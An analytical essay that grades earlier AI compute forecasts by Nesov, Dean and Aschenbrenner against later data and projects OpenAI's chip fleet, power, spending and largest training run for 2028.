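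His starting point was sound. SemiAnalysis had also estimated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs more than 150 MW and that its servers alone cost over $4 billion. The figure of 4e26 FLOP is at the top of the range implied by GPT-4.5's estimated cluster size and training time.

The gigawatt system that Nesov projected was late. At the end of 2025, the largest site in Epoch AI's records was New Carlisle, with 626 MW of IT power, or about 750 MW of facility power. That was 25% below Nesov's figure, but the site's Trainium2 chips provided 0.47 million H100e, less than half the 1.1 million that 500,000 B200s would have provided. Colossus 2 was the first site to reach 1.1 million, in June 2026.

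OpenAI's own site, in Abilene, was even later. It had 211 MW of IT power in January 2026. The Information had reported that the full 1.2 GW was expected by mid-2026, but the last buildings opened around the start of November 2026. According to the same article, the site stopped at that size because the Texas grid operator could supply power for only eight buildings, though Oracle's Larry Ellison had talked of as many as 20.

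Nesov also allowed for training systems spread over neighboring sites. He expected Google to have about 1 GW in Ohio and about another 1 GW across Iowa and Nebraska by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's entries for that date add up to 692 MW of IT power at three Ohio sites (New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster) and 553 MW in Iowa and Nebraska (Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion). At a peak PUE of 1.2, those figures correspond to 0.83 GW and 0.66 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's list is incomplete, so the true totals may be closer to 1 GW. Whether Google trains on either group as a single system isn't public.

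The biggest error was in the training run. OpenAI pretrained Astra on just over 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth of the number Nesov expected, but his estimate of 5e27 FLOP was only three to four times too high. His utilization was also a third above the 30% assumed for Astra, but he counted 16-bit operations, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles the number of operations each chip performs. For a 120-day run, his estimate was therefore too high by a factor of 5 × 1.33 ÷ 2, or about 3.3.

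The construction delay may explain the size of the run. Abilene had two buildings running from December 2025 until May 2026, and two buildings hold roughly as many GPUs as Astra used. OpenAI hasn't said when the run began. If it began during those months, no more GPUs were available at the site, and a delay of less than a year made the run several times smaller.

### Four versions of the 2028 figure

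Nesov has revised his projection for 2028 several times. His FLOP totals use different number formats, so the last column converts them all to 8-bit operations, assuming that halving the bits doubles the speed.

| Version | System | Stated FLOP | Format | 8-bit equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 5 GW | 5e28 | 16-bit | 1e29 |
| Spring 2025 | $140 billion | 5e28 | 16-bit | 1e29 |
| October 2025 | 2 GW of Rubin chips | 8e28 | 4-bit | 4e28 |
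| 2026 | 3 GW of Blackwell chips | 2e28 | 8-bit | 2e28 |

Nesov's October 2025 version cut the projected system from 5 GW to 2 GW, although its stated total for computing power was higher than before. Measured at 8-bit precision, the projection fell by a factor of 2.5 in October 2025 and by a factor of five over the whole period.

The spring 2025 version, *Slowdown After 2028*, extrapolates from spending. The cost of a leading training system had grown about 2.35× a year, from $4–5 billion for 100,000 H100s to an expected $22–28 billion for Abilene. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $140 billion, which Nesov called "borderline plausible". Because computing also gets cheaper, the computing power of a training system would grow 3.55× a year.

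In the discussion that followed, Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027, reached nearly the same rate from the supply side. He multiplied growth in chip efficiency (1.35×), chip production (1.65×) and the share of chips in one training run (1.5×) to get about 3.3×. Neither method rested on good evidence about how many chips a laboratory would commit to one run, so their agreement was weaker support for the rate than it seemed. OpenAI's largest known cluster for a single run grew only about 1.6× to 2.5× a year, from an estimated 40,000–100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5 in 2024 to 253,000 H100e for Astra.

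By October 2025 companies had announced enough sites for Nesov to check the trend against their plans. He was responding to a forecast that OpenAI would have a 10 GW cluster by 2027 or 2028, which its author then withdrew. Nesov pointed out that Nvidia's 10 GW deal covered all of OpenAI's data centers, and that most of them would serve users or run smaller experiments. OpenAI's Stargate announcements covered about 7 GW over three years, spread over several campuses. He argued that a company planning a 5 GW training run would want one very large site, because that keeps every training method available. Since nobody was building one, he expected the largest systems of 2027 and 2028 to have about 2 GW.

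Nesov's estimate from company announcements has held up well so far, and much better than the earlier one from extending the trend. The largest site on Epoch AI's schedule for 2028 is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.26 GW of IT power, followed by New Carlisle with 1.93 GW.

The 2026 version starts from a laboratory's fleet instead. Nesov assumes that a leading laboratory will have 10 GW at the end of 2027 and use 3 GW of it to pretrain a 2028 model for three months at 40% utilization. The original projection assumed 1.7 times as much power, about 2.3 times as much computing power per gigawatt because it assumed chips newer than Blackwell, and a run 1.3 times as long. Together, these differences lower the projected training compute by a factor of about five. His estimate for a 2027 model is now 6e27, still below the 8-bit equivalent of what he first expected for 2026, so he now expects that milestone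 more than a year later.

Even 3 GW may be too high. It is 30% of the fleet, compared with 7–9% for Astra, and more than any single site is likely to have when such a run would start.

### Dean's forecast from chip production

In his April 2025 forecast for AI 2027, Dean projected the world's stock of chips from growth in production and efficiency. He then assigned the leading company, which he assumed would be OpenAI, a share that rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. He converted Hopper and Blackwell chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) the same way Epoch AI does, so their numbers can be compared directly.

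| Quantity | Dean's figure | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | About 6.7 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million sold, 33–42 million running |
| OpenAI's average fleet, 2025 | 1 million | 0.9–1.1 million |
| OpenAI's average fleet, 2026 | 4 million | 3–4 million |
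| xAI's fleet, end of 2025 | About 1.5 million | 0.62 million |
| World AI power, end of 2026 | 29 GW | About 44 GW (26–68 GW) |

The later estimates for 2026 are extrapolations. The chip figures are based on the assumptions that sales grew 2.5-fold this year and that chips take one or two quarters to come into use. The average for OpenAI is based on the assumption that its fleet grew from 1.74 million H100e to between 5.0 and 6.7 million during the year. The power figure is the 20.4 GW of facility power in Epoch AI's database divided by the share of the world's computing capacity that the database covers.

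Dean's world total for 2025, 18 million H100e, is only 10% below actual sales because two errors mostly canceled out. His estimate for the end of 2024 was about 27% too high, and he expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025 when it roughly tripled. If he had started from the right number, he would have forecast about 14 million, 30% too low. If "available" means running rather than sold, his forecast of 18 million was too high, since fewer H100e than that were running.

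His figures for OpenAI were close. He expected the leading company to spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. But he overestimated xAI's fleet by a factor of 2.4. He could base his OpenAI figures on reported costs for the previous year, while for xAI he relied on the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on servers in 2025.

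Power was projected less accurately. Dean's world totals for the end of 2025 imply 830 W per H100e, but OpenAI's 1.9 GW and 1.74 million H100e imply 1,090 W. An analyst who applied Dean's ratio to a correct estimate of OpenAI's fleet would have underestimated its power by about a quarter.

The forecast was least accurate about training runs. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), the scenario's latest public model in late 2025, Agent-0, used 1e27 FLOP. That is twice the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run of that year. The next model, Agent-1, was to reach 4e27 FLOP by February 2026, eight times the Grok 4 estimate and about three times the compute used in Astra's pretraining, which came months later.

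Dean projected 4e27 operations by assuming that about 650,000 H100e would train the model for eight months. He got the number of H100e by multiplying a world stock of 18 million by a 9% share for the leading company and a 40% share for training. His estimates of the world stock and the company's share were good, but Astra used only about 253,000 H100e for three or four months. As with Nesov's projection, 8-bit arithmetic offset part of the error, because Dean counted 16-bit operations.

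Part of the gap arises because his figure includes training done after pretraining. He expected reinforcement learning and other later training to take half of the training compute in 2025, which leaves about 2e27 FLOP for Agent-1's pretraining, only 1.3 to 1.7 times Astra's. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used on Astra after pretraining, so the error could be anywhere from small to threefold.

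Dean originally labeled his forecasts of production and distribution "uncertain but informed" and called the section on how a company uses its chips a best guess. His errors were mostly larger where he had been less confident.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, estimates that overall quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The median pace rises to 84% if all 15 graded predictions have equal weight, and seven of those predictions concern compute. Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The paper's best guess, which it calls extremely uncertain, is that no leading company had carried out a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5.

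### Aschenbrenner's powers of ten

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a table of the largest training clusters in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", chapter IIIa of *Situational Awareness*. Each cluster in the table is ten times the size of the one before.

| Year | Computing power | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Billions of dollars |
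| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions |

The 2026 row was right as a forecast of the largest site. Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e and 1.25 GW of IT power in late November 2026, and Abilene had 1.02 million H100e and about 1.15 GW of facility power. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, they would cost about $47 billion and $31 billion, respectively. The test was easy, since anything from about 300,000 to 3 million rounds to 1 million at the nearest power of ten, but Aschenbrenner made the forecast more than two years ahead. At the time, according to SemiAnalysis, several laboratories were still racing to build clusters of over 100,000 GPUs.

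Two errors in his power figures offset each other. His table uses 1,000 W per H100e for every year, which was too low for 2024, when a cluster of H100s needed over 1,500 W per chip. He also left out efficiency improvements, which brought Abilene down to about 1,130 W per H100e by 2026. This omission matters more for 2028, when 10 million H100e of Rubin chips would need only about 5 GW of facility power, and 10 GW would support about 20 million H100e. The last row's 10 million H100e and 10 GW are therefore two different forecasts.

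The 2026 row is about four times too high as a forecast of what one training run uses. Astra used only about a quarter of the H100e that Abilene now has, and SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Aschenbrenner expected the leading cluster to be 100 times as fast as GPT-4's. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. Astra's GPUs are together about 35 times as fast as those A100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 70 times as fast if they use 8-bit floating point, which A100s don't support. His trend was therefore only modestly too fast in total operations.

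He expected total shipments of 5–10 million H100-class chips in 2024 and tens of millions in 2026. The 2024 figure was probably too high, since cumulative sales through the end of that year were only about 6.7 million H100 equivalents. Extrapolated sales for 2026 are about 33 million H100 equivalents, which fits his forecast, but "tens of millions" covers a wide range.

### The usual error at each link

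| Link | Errors found | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| World computing power | 10% against chips sold, 13–50% against chips running | Too low or too high, depending on the definition |
| One laboratory's fleet | About 10% for OpenAI, 2.4× for xAI | Too high for xAI |
| Power per H100e | 24–33% | Too low |
| Largest site | 2.4× (Nesov, end of 2025), up to 1.5× (Aschenbrenner, 2026) | Nesov too high, Aschenbrenner too low |
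| Date of the largest site | 5–10 months | Too early |
| Chips in one training run | 2.6–5× | Too high |
| Training compute | 1.3–4× | Too high |

The errors grow toward the end of the chain, where the public evidence is weakest. For a projection two years ahead, it seems reasonable to allow a factor of 1.5 either way for the world total, 2 for a laboratory's fleet or the largest site, and 3 to 4 for a training run. These allowances are judgments based on only three projections. The tests of the training run all rely on Astra, so an undisclosed larger run would improve all three scores.

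All three forecasters assigned too many chips to a single run, so averaging their projections would not have removed the error. A new projection should start from the shares of their fleets that laboratories have used for a single run.

The switch to 8-bit arithmetic reduced the error in FLOP by about half in each case. A forecaster can't count on the same luck in 2028, because a projection that already uses 8-bit speeds would get a similar boost only if laboratories moved their largest runs to 4-bit arithmetic.

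Errors in the projected date and size of the largest site are also related. Nesov's figure for the end of 2025 was 2.4 times too high because the capacity arrived about half a year late. Applying a delay to each building and then halving the total would correct for the same error twice.

### Which 2028 claims are still open

Nesov's original 5 GW and Aschenbrenner's 10 GW look out of reach for a single site. Fairwater Wisconsin's 2.26 GW of IT power is about 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power, and its last buildings could easily slip into 2029. A site not yet started could hardly reach 5 GW in two years, since Colossus 2 took 16 months to reach its first gigawatt. Both projections are also well above the historical trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in June 2030. If power doubles every year until then, the leading supercomputer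 will need about 2.3 GW in mid-2028.

A training run across several sites could still be larger, since Epoch AI considers even a 10 GW run technically feasible that way. Nesov's original total of 5e28 FLOP would require about 10 million H100e running for 100 days at 30% utilization if the operations are 8-bit, which nearly matches Aschenbrenner's figure. Ten million H100e would be 21–37% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2028 if that fleet grows 2.5-fold to threefold a year. A run that finishes in 2028 would have to start earlier, with a smaller fleet, so a run of this size by then is unlikely but not yet ruled out.

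Nesov's newer figure of 2e28 FLOP is more realistic. Reaching it would take about 3.9 million H100e running for 100 days, which would require nearly all of the completed Fairwater Wisconsin campus or several smaller sites together. Whether OpenAI could do this in 2028 depends mostly on when the new buildings in Wisconsin and at Shackelford open.

Dean's forecast ends in December 2027, so it can be compared with a projection for 1 January 2028. The world stock he forecast, 100 million H100e, is on course. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, about 136 million H100e will have been sold by the end of that year and 85 to 107 million will be running. He also forecast that the leading company would have 15–20 million H100e and about 10 GW, which it is too early to judge. The 10 GW matches Nesov's newer assumption and is slightly below the 12 GW that OpenAI's internal forecast might imply,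 though OpenAI's revenue problems could keep it from getting there.

The next projected date is March 2027, when Dean's Agent-2 was to finish training with 2e28 FLOP. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, that would have required about 1.1 million H100e running for a full year at 30% utilization. That is roughly four times as many H100e as OpenAI used to pretrain Astra, running for three to four times as long.

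## A worked projection for OpenAI in 2028

OpenAI is the easiest large laboratory to project because it has disclosed its electrical capacity at the end of three successive years. It had 1.9 GW and about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI would have about 11 million H100e on 1 January 2028 at the same ratio.

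That calculation leaves out two factors. The chips OpenAI adds in 2027 and 2028 will do far more computing per gigawatt than the ones it had in 2025, which raises the estimate, and many of the buildings will open late, which lowers it. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI can pay for 12 GW. The inputs below replace the old ones.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2026 | 5 GW | Low end of the 5–6 GW in outside forecasts, because OpenAI's spending might rent as little as 4 GW |
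| Fleet at the end of 2026 | 5.2 million H100e | 1.74 million, plus 3.1 GW of GB200 and B300 chips at 1.12 million per GW |
| Computing power added in 2027 | 1.9 million H100e per GW | Half B300 and half Rubin, by power |
| Computing power added in 2028 | 2.8 million H100e per GW | Rubin |
| Construction delay | 8 months | Central allowance for sites under construction |
| Annual rent for the first 5 GW | $13 billion per GW | OpenAI's 2025 spending and its Oracle contract |
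| Annual rent for later capacity | $17 billion per GW | $13 billion, scaled up for Rubin's higher cost ($50 billion per GW instead of $38 billion) |

All gigawatts here are IT power. The fleet, in millions of H100e, is then

fleet = 5.2 + 1.9 × GW added in 2027 + 2.8 × GW added in 2028

The formula assumes that OpenAI retires no chips before the end of 2028 and, for lack of a better estimate, that AMD's chips and OpenAI's own Broadcom chips match Nvidia's. The 2028 value for H100e per gigawatt is close to the 2.9 million implied by Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, which projects 2.5 million H100e on 857 MW at a site in Texas.

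### The power route

If OpenAI had 12 GW running on 1 January 2028, it would have added 7 GW in 2027, and the fleet would be 18.5 million H100e. But if the 7 GW was due to open evenly through the year and all of it is eight months late, only a third will be running by that date, for a total of 7.3 GW and 9.6 million H100e. This is close to the original 11 million only because two large corrections nearly cancel.

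The poor record of OpenAI's sites justifies assuming eight months rather than four. Perfil's *Oracle Corp. aplazó las fechas de finalización de los centros de datos* relays a Bloomberg report that Oracle delayed completion of some OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028, mostly because of shortages of workers and materials. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* finds that OpenAI's sites are slower to build than competitors' sites, even though OpenAI's partners build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

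The American midterm elections of November 2026 could add to the delays. Voters backed candidates who want to slow data center construction in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, which have over 40% of the country's planned capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*, senior OpenAI leaders were discussing the next morning whether to reset expectations for 2027. Two days later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the expansion would go ahead (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*). Many approved projects will continue anyway, so the middle case makes no extra allowance for the elections.

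The only company figure available for projecting capacity at the end of 2028 is for 2030. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it expected to reach 30 GW by 2030, according to Quartz (2026). A straight line from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030 adds 6 GW a year. With the same eight-month delay, OpenAI would end 2028 with all of the capacity planned for 2027 and a third of the addition planned for 2028, or 14 GW in total. The formula converts this to 28 million H100e.

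A projection of 14 GW is probably too high. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that OpenAI has 10 GW under contract in the United States, a goal it had originally set for 2029. OpenAI's largest newer projects will mostly arrive too late to add to the 2028 total. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) lists 8 GW in Ohio, arriving in stages through 2032, and 3.2 GW of contracted electricity in Georgia, arriving between 2028 and 2032.

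Adding up named sites also gives a lower figure. Stargate UAE should add about 1.8 million H100e by September 2028, after an eight-month delay. TensorWave's 457 MW of AMD chips would add 1.3 million if they match Rubin's computing power per gigawatt. Together with the 5.2 million from 2026, that makes about 8 million at the end of 2028. Milam and Shackelford would bring the total to 14 million, but neither had power in July 2026. OpenAI also rents a lot of capacity at sites that outside observers haven't linked to it, which will close some of the gap.

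### The spending route

In a year, OpenAI can spend its revenue plus the cash it is willing and able to burn. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to $105 billion. In February, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had forecast a burn of $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. The forecast for 2026 has therefore risen by 80%, but the two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so OpenAI is mostly spending the money sooner.

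OpenAI's July plan for 2026 through 2030 includes $840 billion of revenue, $278 billion of cash burn and $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Revenue plus cash burn gives total planned spending of $1,118 billion, of which compute is 77%. This share is approximate. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the compute figure was about $600 billion in February and that the two figures may cover different categories.

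OpenAI's first 5 GW cost $65 billion a year to rent, and each later gigawatt costs $17 billion. With money in billions of dollars, the capacity OpenAI can afford is

GW = 5 + (0.77 × (annual revenue + annual cash burn) − 65) ÷ 17

Revenue and burn here are annual rates at the date of the projection. We can test the formula on OpenAI's plan. Subtracting the forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2030 from the $840 billion of revenue planned for 2026 to 2030 leaves $349 billion for 2028 and 2029, perhaps $145 billion and $204 billion. The annual revenue rate would be about $125 billion on 1 January 2028 and $175 billion at the end of that year. The plan also leaves about $65 billion a year of cash burn for 2028 to 2030, so the burn rate on 1 January 2028 might be $50 billion. At these rates, OpenAI could pay for 9.1 GW at the start of 2028 and 12 GW at the end.

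OpenAI's financial plan would nearly pay for its forecast capacity at the start of the year, but it falls well short of paying for the 18 GW on the line to 30 GW. Cheaper chips of its own could close some of that gap. Without them, the plan would not pay for the 30 GW target at current rents.

OpenAI's revenue is already about 20% below its internal target. The middle case assumes that the shortfall continues, which gives annual revenue of $100 billion on 1 January and $140 billion on 31 December. It also assumes that OpenAI burns cash at $40 billion a year on the first date and $50 billion a year on the second. OpenAI could just about cover this with the money it has, since it held more than $100 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026). The formula gives 7.5 GW (10.0 million H100e) on 1 January and 9.8 GW (16.4 million H100e)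 on 31 December.

This is still fairly optimistic about revenue. To reach $100 billion by January 2028, it would have to double in 13 months from $50 billion in late November 2026, after two months of stalled growth.

### The chip route, and why the three disagree

About 85–107 million H100e will be running worldwide at the start of 2028 if chip sales grow 2.5-fold in 2027. Another 2.5-fold increase in 2028 would bring the total to about 216–272 million by the end of that year. But much of the growth in 2027 comes from replacing Blackwell with Rubin, and 2028 may bring no similar jump. If sales grow only 1.7-fold in 2028, the total at the end of the year will be about 194–231 million.

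OpenAI's share was 11–15% at the end of 2025. With a 12% share of the middle values, it would have 11.5 million H100e at the start of 2028 (12% of 96 million) and 28 million at the end (12% of 230 million).

| Route (middle values) | 1 January 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 7.3 GW, 9.6 million H100e | 14 GW, 28 million H100e |
| Spending | 7.5 GW, 10.0 million | 9.8 GW, 16.4 million |
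| Chip deliveries at a 12% share | 11.5 million | 28 million |

Power and spending limit OpenAI's fleet because OpenAI can't run chips without power or use chips it can't afford. The chip figure is not a fixed limit, since OpenAI's share of chips could rise if it outbids others or fall if it runs short of money. The 12% share is only a guess about how that competition ends. The best estimate is therefore the lower of the power and spending figures, with the chip figure as a check.

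The three routes agree reasonably well for the start of 2028. The power and spending limits are almost equal and both are uncertain, so the real figure is more likely to fall below 9.6 million than above it. OpenAI would exceed 9.6 million only if both limits turn out higher than projected.

The power and chip estimates for the end of the year are both 28 million, and the spending estimate is little more than half that. The agreement between the first two isn't very reassuring, because the power estimate is based on OpenAI's ambitions and the chip estimate assumes that OpenAI keeps pace with an industry whose biggest buyers pay out of their profits. In the spending estimate, OpenAI's share of the world's running chips falls to 6–9%. That would be a big change from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI grew faster than the industry, but its rivals are better funded now. Anthropic raised more than $100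 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to Dina, while OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion.

The spending figure could be too low if chips become plentiful. Owners of data centers built for OpenAI would then have to find other tenants or lower the rent. If new capacity rented for $13 billion per gigawatt instead of $17 billion, OpenAI could afford about 21 million H100e. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Milam, $32.5 billion for 857 MW, is low enough for an owner to charge that rent.

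### Low, middle and high cases

Where a cell in the next table has two values, they are for 1 January and 31 December 2028. In the row for computing power, they are for capacity added in 2027 and in 2028.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity planned for the end of 2027 | 10 GW | 12 GW | 12 GW |
| Construction delay | 8 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Annual revenue | $70 billion / $100 billion | $100 billion / $140 billion | $125 billion / $175 billion |
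| Annual cash burn | $30 billion / $30 billion | $40 billion / $50 billion | $50 billion / $65 billion |
| Million H100e per added GW | 1.5 / 2.4 | 1.9 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 3.5 |
| Power limit | 6.7 GW / 12.2 GW | 7.3 GW / 14 GW | 9.7 GW / 16 GW |
| Spending limit | 5.7 GW / 7.1 GW | 7.5 GW / 9.8 GW | 9.1 GW / 12.0 GW |
| **Fleet on 1 January 2028** | **6.3 million H100e** | **9.6 million** | **14.6 million** |
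| **Fleet on 31 December 2028** | **9.6 million H100e** | **16.6 million** | **24.8 million** |

Readers can recompute a fleet by taking the lower limit at each date, subtracting the previous date's figure to find the gigawatts added each year, and putting these into the fleet formula with that column's values. For the middle case at the end of 2028, this gives 5.2 + 1.9 × 2.3 + 2.8 × 2.5 = 16.6 million, slightly above the spending route's 16.4 million because the late buildings open in 2028 and get newer chips.

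In the low case, OpenAI's revenue grows by 40% in 13 months and investors become more cautious. Three quarters of the capacity added in 2027 uses B300 chips, and the capacity added in 2028 provides the 2.4 million H100e per gigawatt that Epoch AI expects from the new buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin. In the high case, OpenAI meets its financial plan and Rubin achieves the density Nvidia claims for it. Money is the tighter limit in every case and on every date, except in the middle case on 1 January.

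### What past growth would require

Applying a constant growth rate to the 1.74 million H100e of 2025 gives much larger fleets for the end of 2028. The power and rent in the table apply if OpenAI follows the middle case through 2027 and makes up the difference in 2028 with Rubin chips.

| Annual growth | Fleet (million H100e) | IT power | Annual rent | Share of the world's running chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
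| 2.5× | 27 | 13.5 GW | $210 billion | 10–14% |
| 3× | 47 | 21 GW | $330 billion | 17–25% |
| 4× | 112 | 44 GW | $730 billion | 41–59% |

OpenAI's own plan would provide about $185 billion a year for compute at the end of 2028 (0.77 × 240). Even growth of 2.5× a year would cost slightly more than that, although there might be enough power and chips for it. Growth of 3× a year would also need more than the 18 GW OpenAI would have by then on its path to 30 GW, even without delays. Growth of 4× a year would need nearly 50% more power than OpenAI hopes to have in 2030.

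### The largest training run

A 120-day run has to begin in early September to finish by the end of the year. In the middle case, the fleet would be about 7.8 million H100e in September 2027 and 13.8 million in September 2028.

Abilene, with 1.0 million H100e, is likely to be the largest uniform site OpenAI can use in September 2027. At 30% utilization, a 120-day run there comes to

1.0e6 × 1.979e15 × 0.3 × 1.037e7 seconds = 6.2e27 FLOP

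This is four to five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining. A run of this size would occupy 13% of the fleet, within the 10–25% that seems realistic for 2028. It also fits Nvidia's statement that OpenAI's next run will use 400,000 GPUs.

Stargate UAE could be the largest site in September 2028. Epoch AI's June schedule has it reaching 2.0 million H100e in January 2028, and the eight-month allowance moves this to the beginning of September, just in time for the run. A run there would reach 1.2e28 FLOP. OpenAI might prefer to train its most valuable model in the United States, where Milam's 2.5 million H100e would allow 1.5e28 FLOP if the site were ready. If neither site is available, Abilene would still be the largest site OpenAI could use, and the run would be no larger than a year earlier. Shackelford's 3.6 million H100e will almost certainly come too late for a run that ends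 in 2028.

Training across several sites removes that limit. If OpenAI committed 25% of its fleet to the run in September 2028, about 3.5 million H100e, it would reach 2.2e28 FLOP, minus a few percent lost to communication between sites. The high cases below assume several sites and 25% of the high-case fleet.

| Run ending | Case | Million H100e | Utilization | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
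| 1 January 2028 | Low | 0.5 | 20% | 100 | 1.7e27 |
| | Middle | 1.0 | 30% | 120 | 6.2e27 |
| | High | 2.6 | 40% | 120 | 2.1e28 |
| 31 December 2028 | Low | 1.0 | 20% | 100 | 3.4e27 |
| | Middle | 2.0 | 30% | 120 | 1.2e28 |
| | High | 5.2 | 40% | 120 | 4.3e28 |

The low case is about 3.5 times below the middle case and the high case is about 3.5 times above it, which happens to match the factor of 3 to 4 that earlier projections suggest allowing for error. The middle figures are for pretraining alone. If OpenAI spent half of the 120 days on reinforcement learning at 5% utilization, the total for the end of 2028 would fall from 1.2e28 to about 7e27 FLOP.

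OpenAI is unlikely to run short of money for training. Its February plan set aside nearly $440 billion for training through 2030, out of $665 billion for training and running models, according to The Decoder. Whether it will put that money into one large run or many experiments is much less certain.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the fleet on 31 December 2028 after changing one input of the middle case at a time. With all inputs unchanged, the fleet is 17 million H100e.

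| Input | Range | Fleet (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and cash burn | Low case to high case | 10–23 |
| Compute's share of spending | 62.5% to 87.5% | 13–20 |
| Annual rent per later gigawatt | $22 billion to $13 billion | 14–21 |
| OpenAI's reported gigawatts | Facility power or IT power | 12–17 |
| H100e per added gigawatt | Low case to high case | 15–19 |
| Construction delay | 4 to 12 months | 16–19 |

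The range for compute's share is based on 2026, when OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute. Its revenue and cash burn that year add up to $80 billion, so the share was 62.5% if the plan held. If the $20 billion of extra cash burn also went entirely to compute, the share was 87.5%. The higher rent in the table assumes another 30% increase like the one in 2026.

A longer construction delay slightly increases the projected fleet at the end of 2028, because money is the limit by then and buildings that open late get better chips. The delay matters much more for 1 January 2028, when a 12-month delay would leave OpenAI with the 5.2 million H100e it had a year earlier. Varying the capacity at the end of 2026 from 4 to 6 GW changes the December 2028 result by less than 10%, because those gigawatts contain older chips.

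The number of chips is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate of the training run's total computation. It varies by a factor of 5.2 between the low and high cases for December, compared with 2 for utilization and 1.2 for the length of the run.

### How the errors combine

Suppose an estimate multiplies four inputs, each of which could be too high or too low by some factor: 1.4 for the power of the buildings, 1.5 for computing power per gigawatt, 1.5 for the opening dates and 2 for the laboratory's share. If all four were off by their full factor in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 1.4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 6.3. An estimate of 17 million would then become a range from 3 million to 105 million, which is too wide to be useful.

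Independent errors rarely line up like that, because some are too high while others are too low. The usual rule for independent errors applies to the logarithms of the factors:

combined factor = exp(√(ln²1.4 + ln²1.5 + ln²1.5 + ln²2)) = 2.6

The largest error factor, the one for the laboratory's share, has the most effect on the combined error factor. Reducing it from 2 to 1.5 would lower the combined factor from 2.6 to 2.2, while removing the error in building power entirely would lower it only to 2.5.

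These errors aren't independent, though. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor would be 4.3. Funding is the most important shared cause. Friar had already told colleagues by spring 2026 that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future contracts if revenue grew too slowly, according to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. If its revenue disappointed again, nearly every input would get worse at once: OpenAI could rent less, its landlords would find it harder to borrow, their buildings would open later, and OpenAI would have fewer new chips to put into a single run.

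Restrictions on construction could act the same way, since Abilene, Milam and Shackelford are all in Texas. Some shared causes have effects that offset each other. An industry-wide shortage of money would also lower rents and component prices, so OpenAI would get more computing power for each dollar.

The low and high cases for the fleet differ from the middle case by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, which is less than the factor of 2 that earlier projections suggest. A factor of 2 would give 8–33 million H100e at the end of 2028. The top of that range is less plausible than the bottom because it would require more power and money than even the high case allows. A fair range is about 8–28 million, with the upper end taken from the power-based estimate.

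### Comparison with other forecasts

Most published forecasts for the end of 2027 are higher than the middle case's 7.3 GW. Nesov assumes 10 GW for a leading laboratory. Dean's 2025 forecast also has 10 GW, with 15–20 million H100e, up to about twice the 9.6 million projected here. Both figures are for the leading company, which may no longer be OpenAI. In the April memo that Quartz covers, OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 7–8 GW by the end of 2027. If that is right and OpenAI's sites are late, the two companies would have about the same capacity.

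FutureSearch (2026) gives a much lower figure of 2.2 GW for OpenAI at the end of 2027. It seems to have started from Abilene and added a few new campuses, which leaves out most of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI already had in 2025. This lower figure is therefore not a good reason to reduce the estimate.

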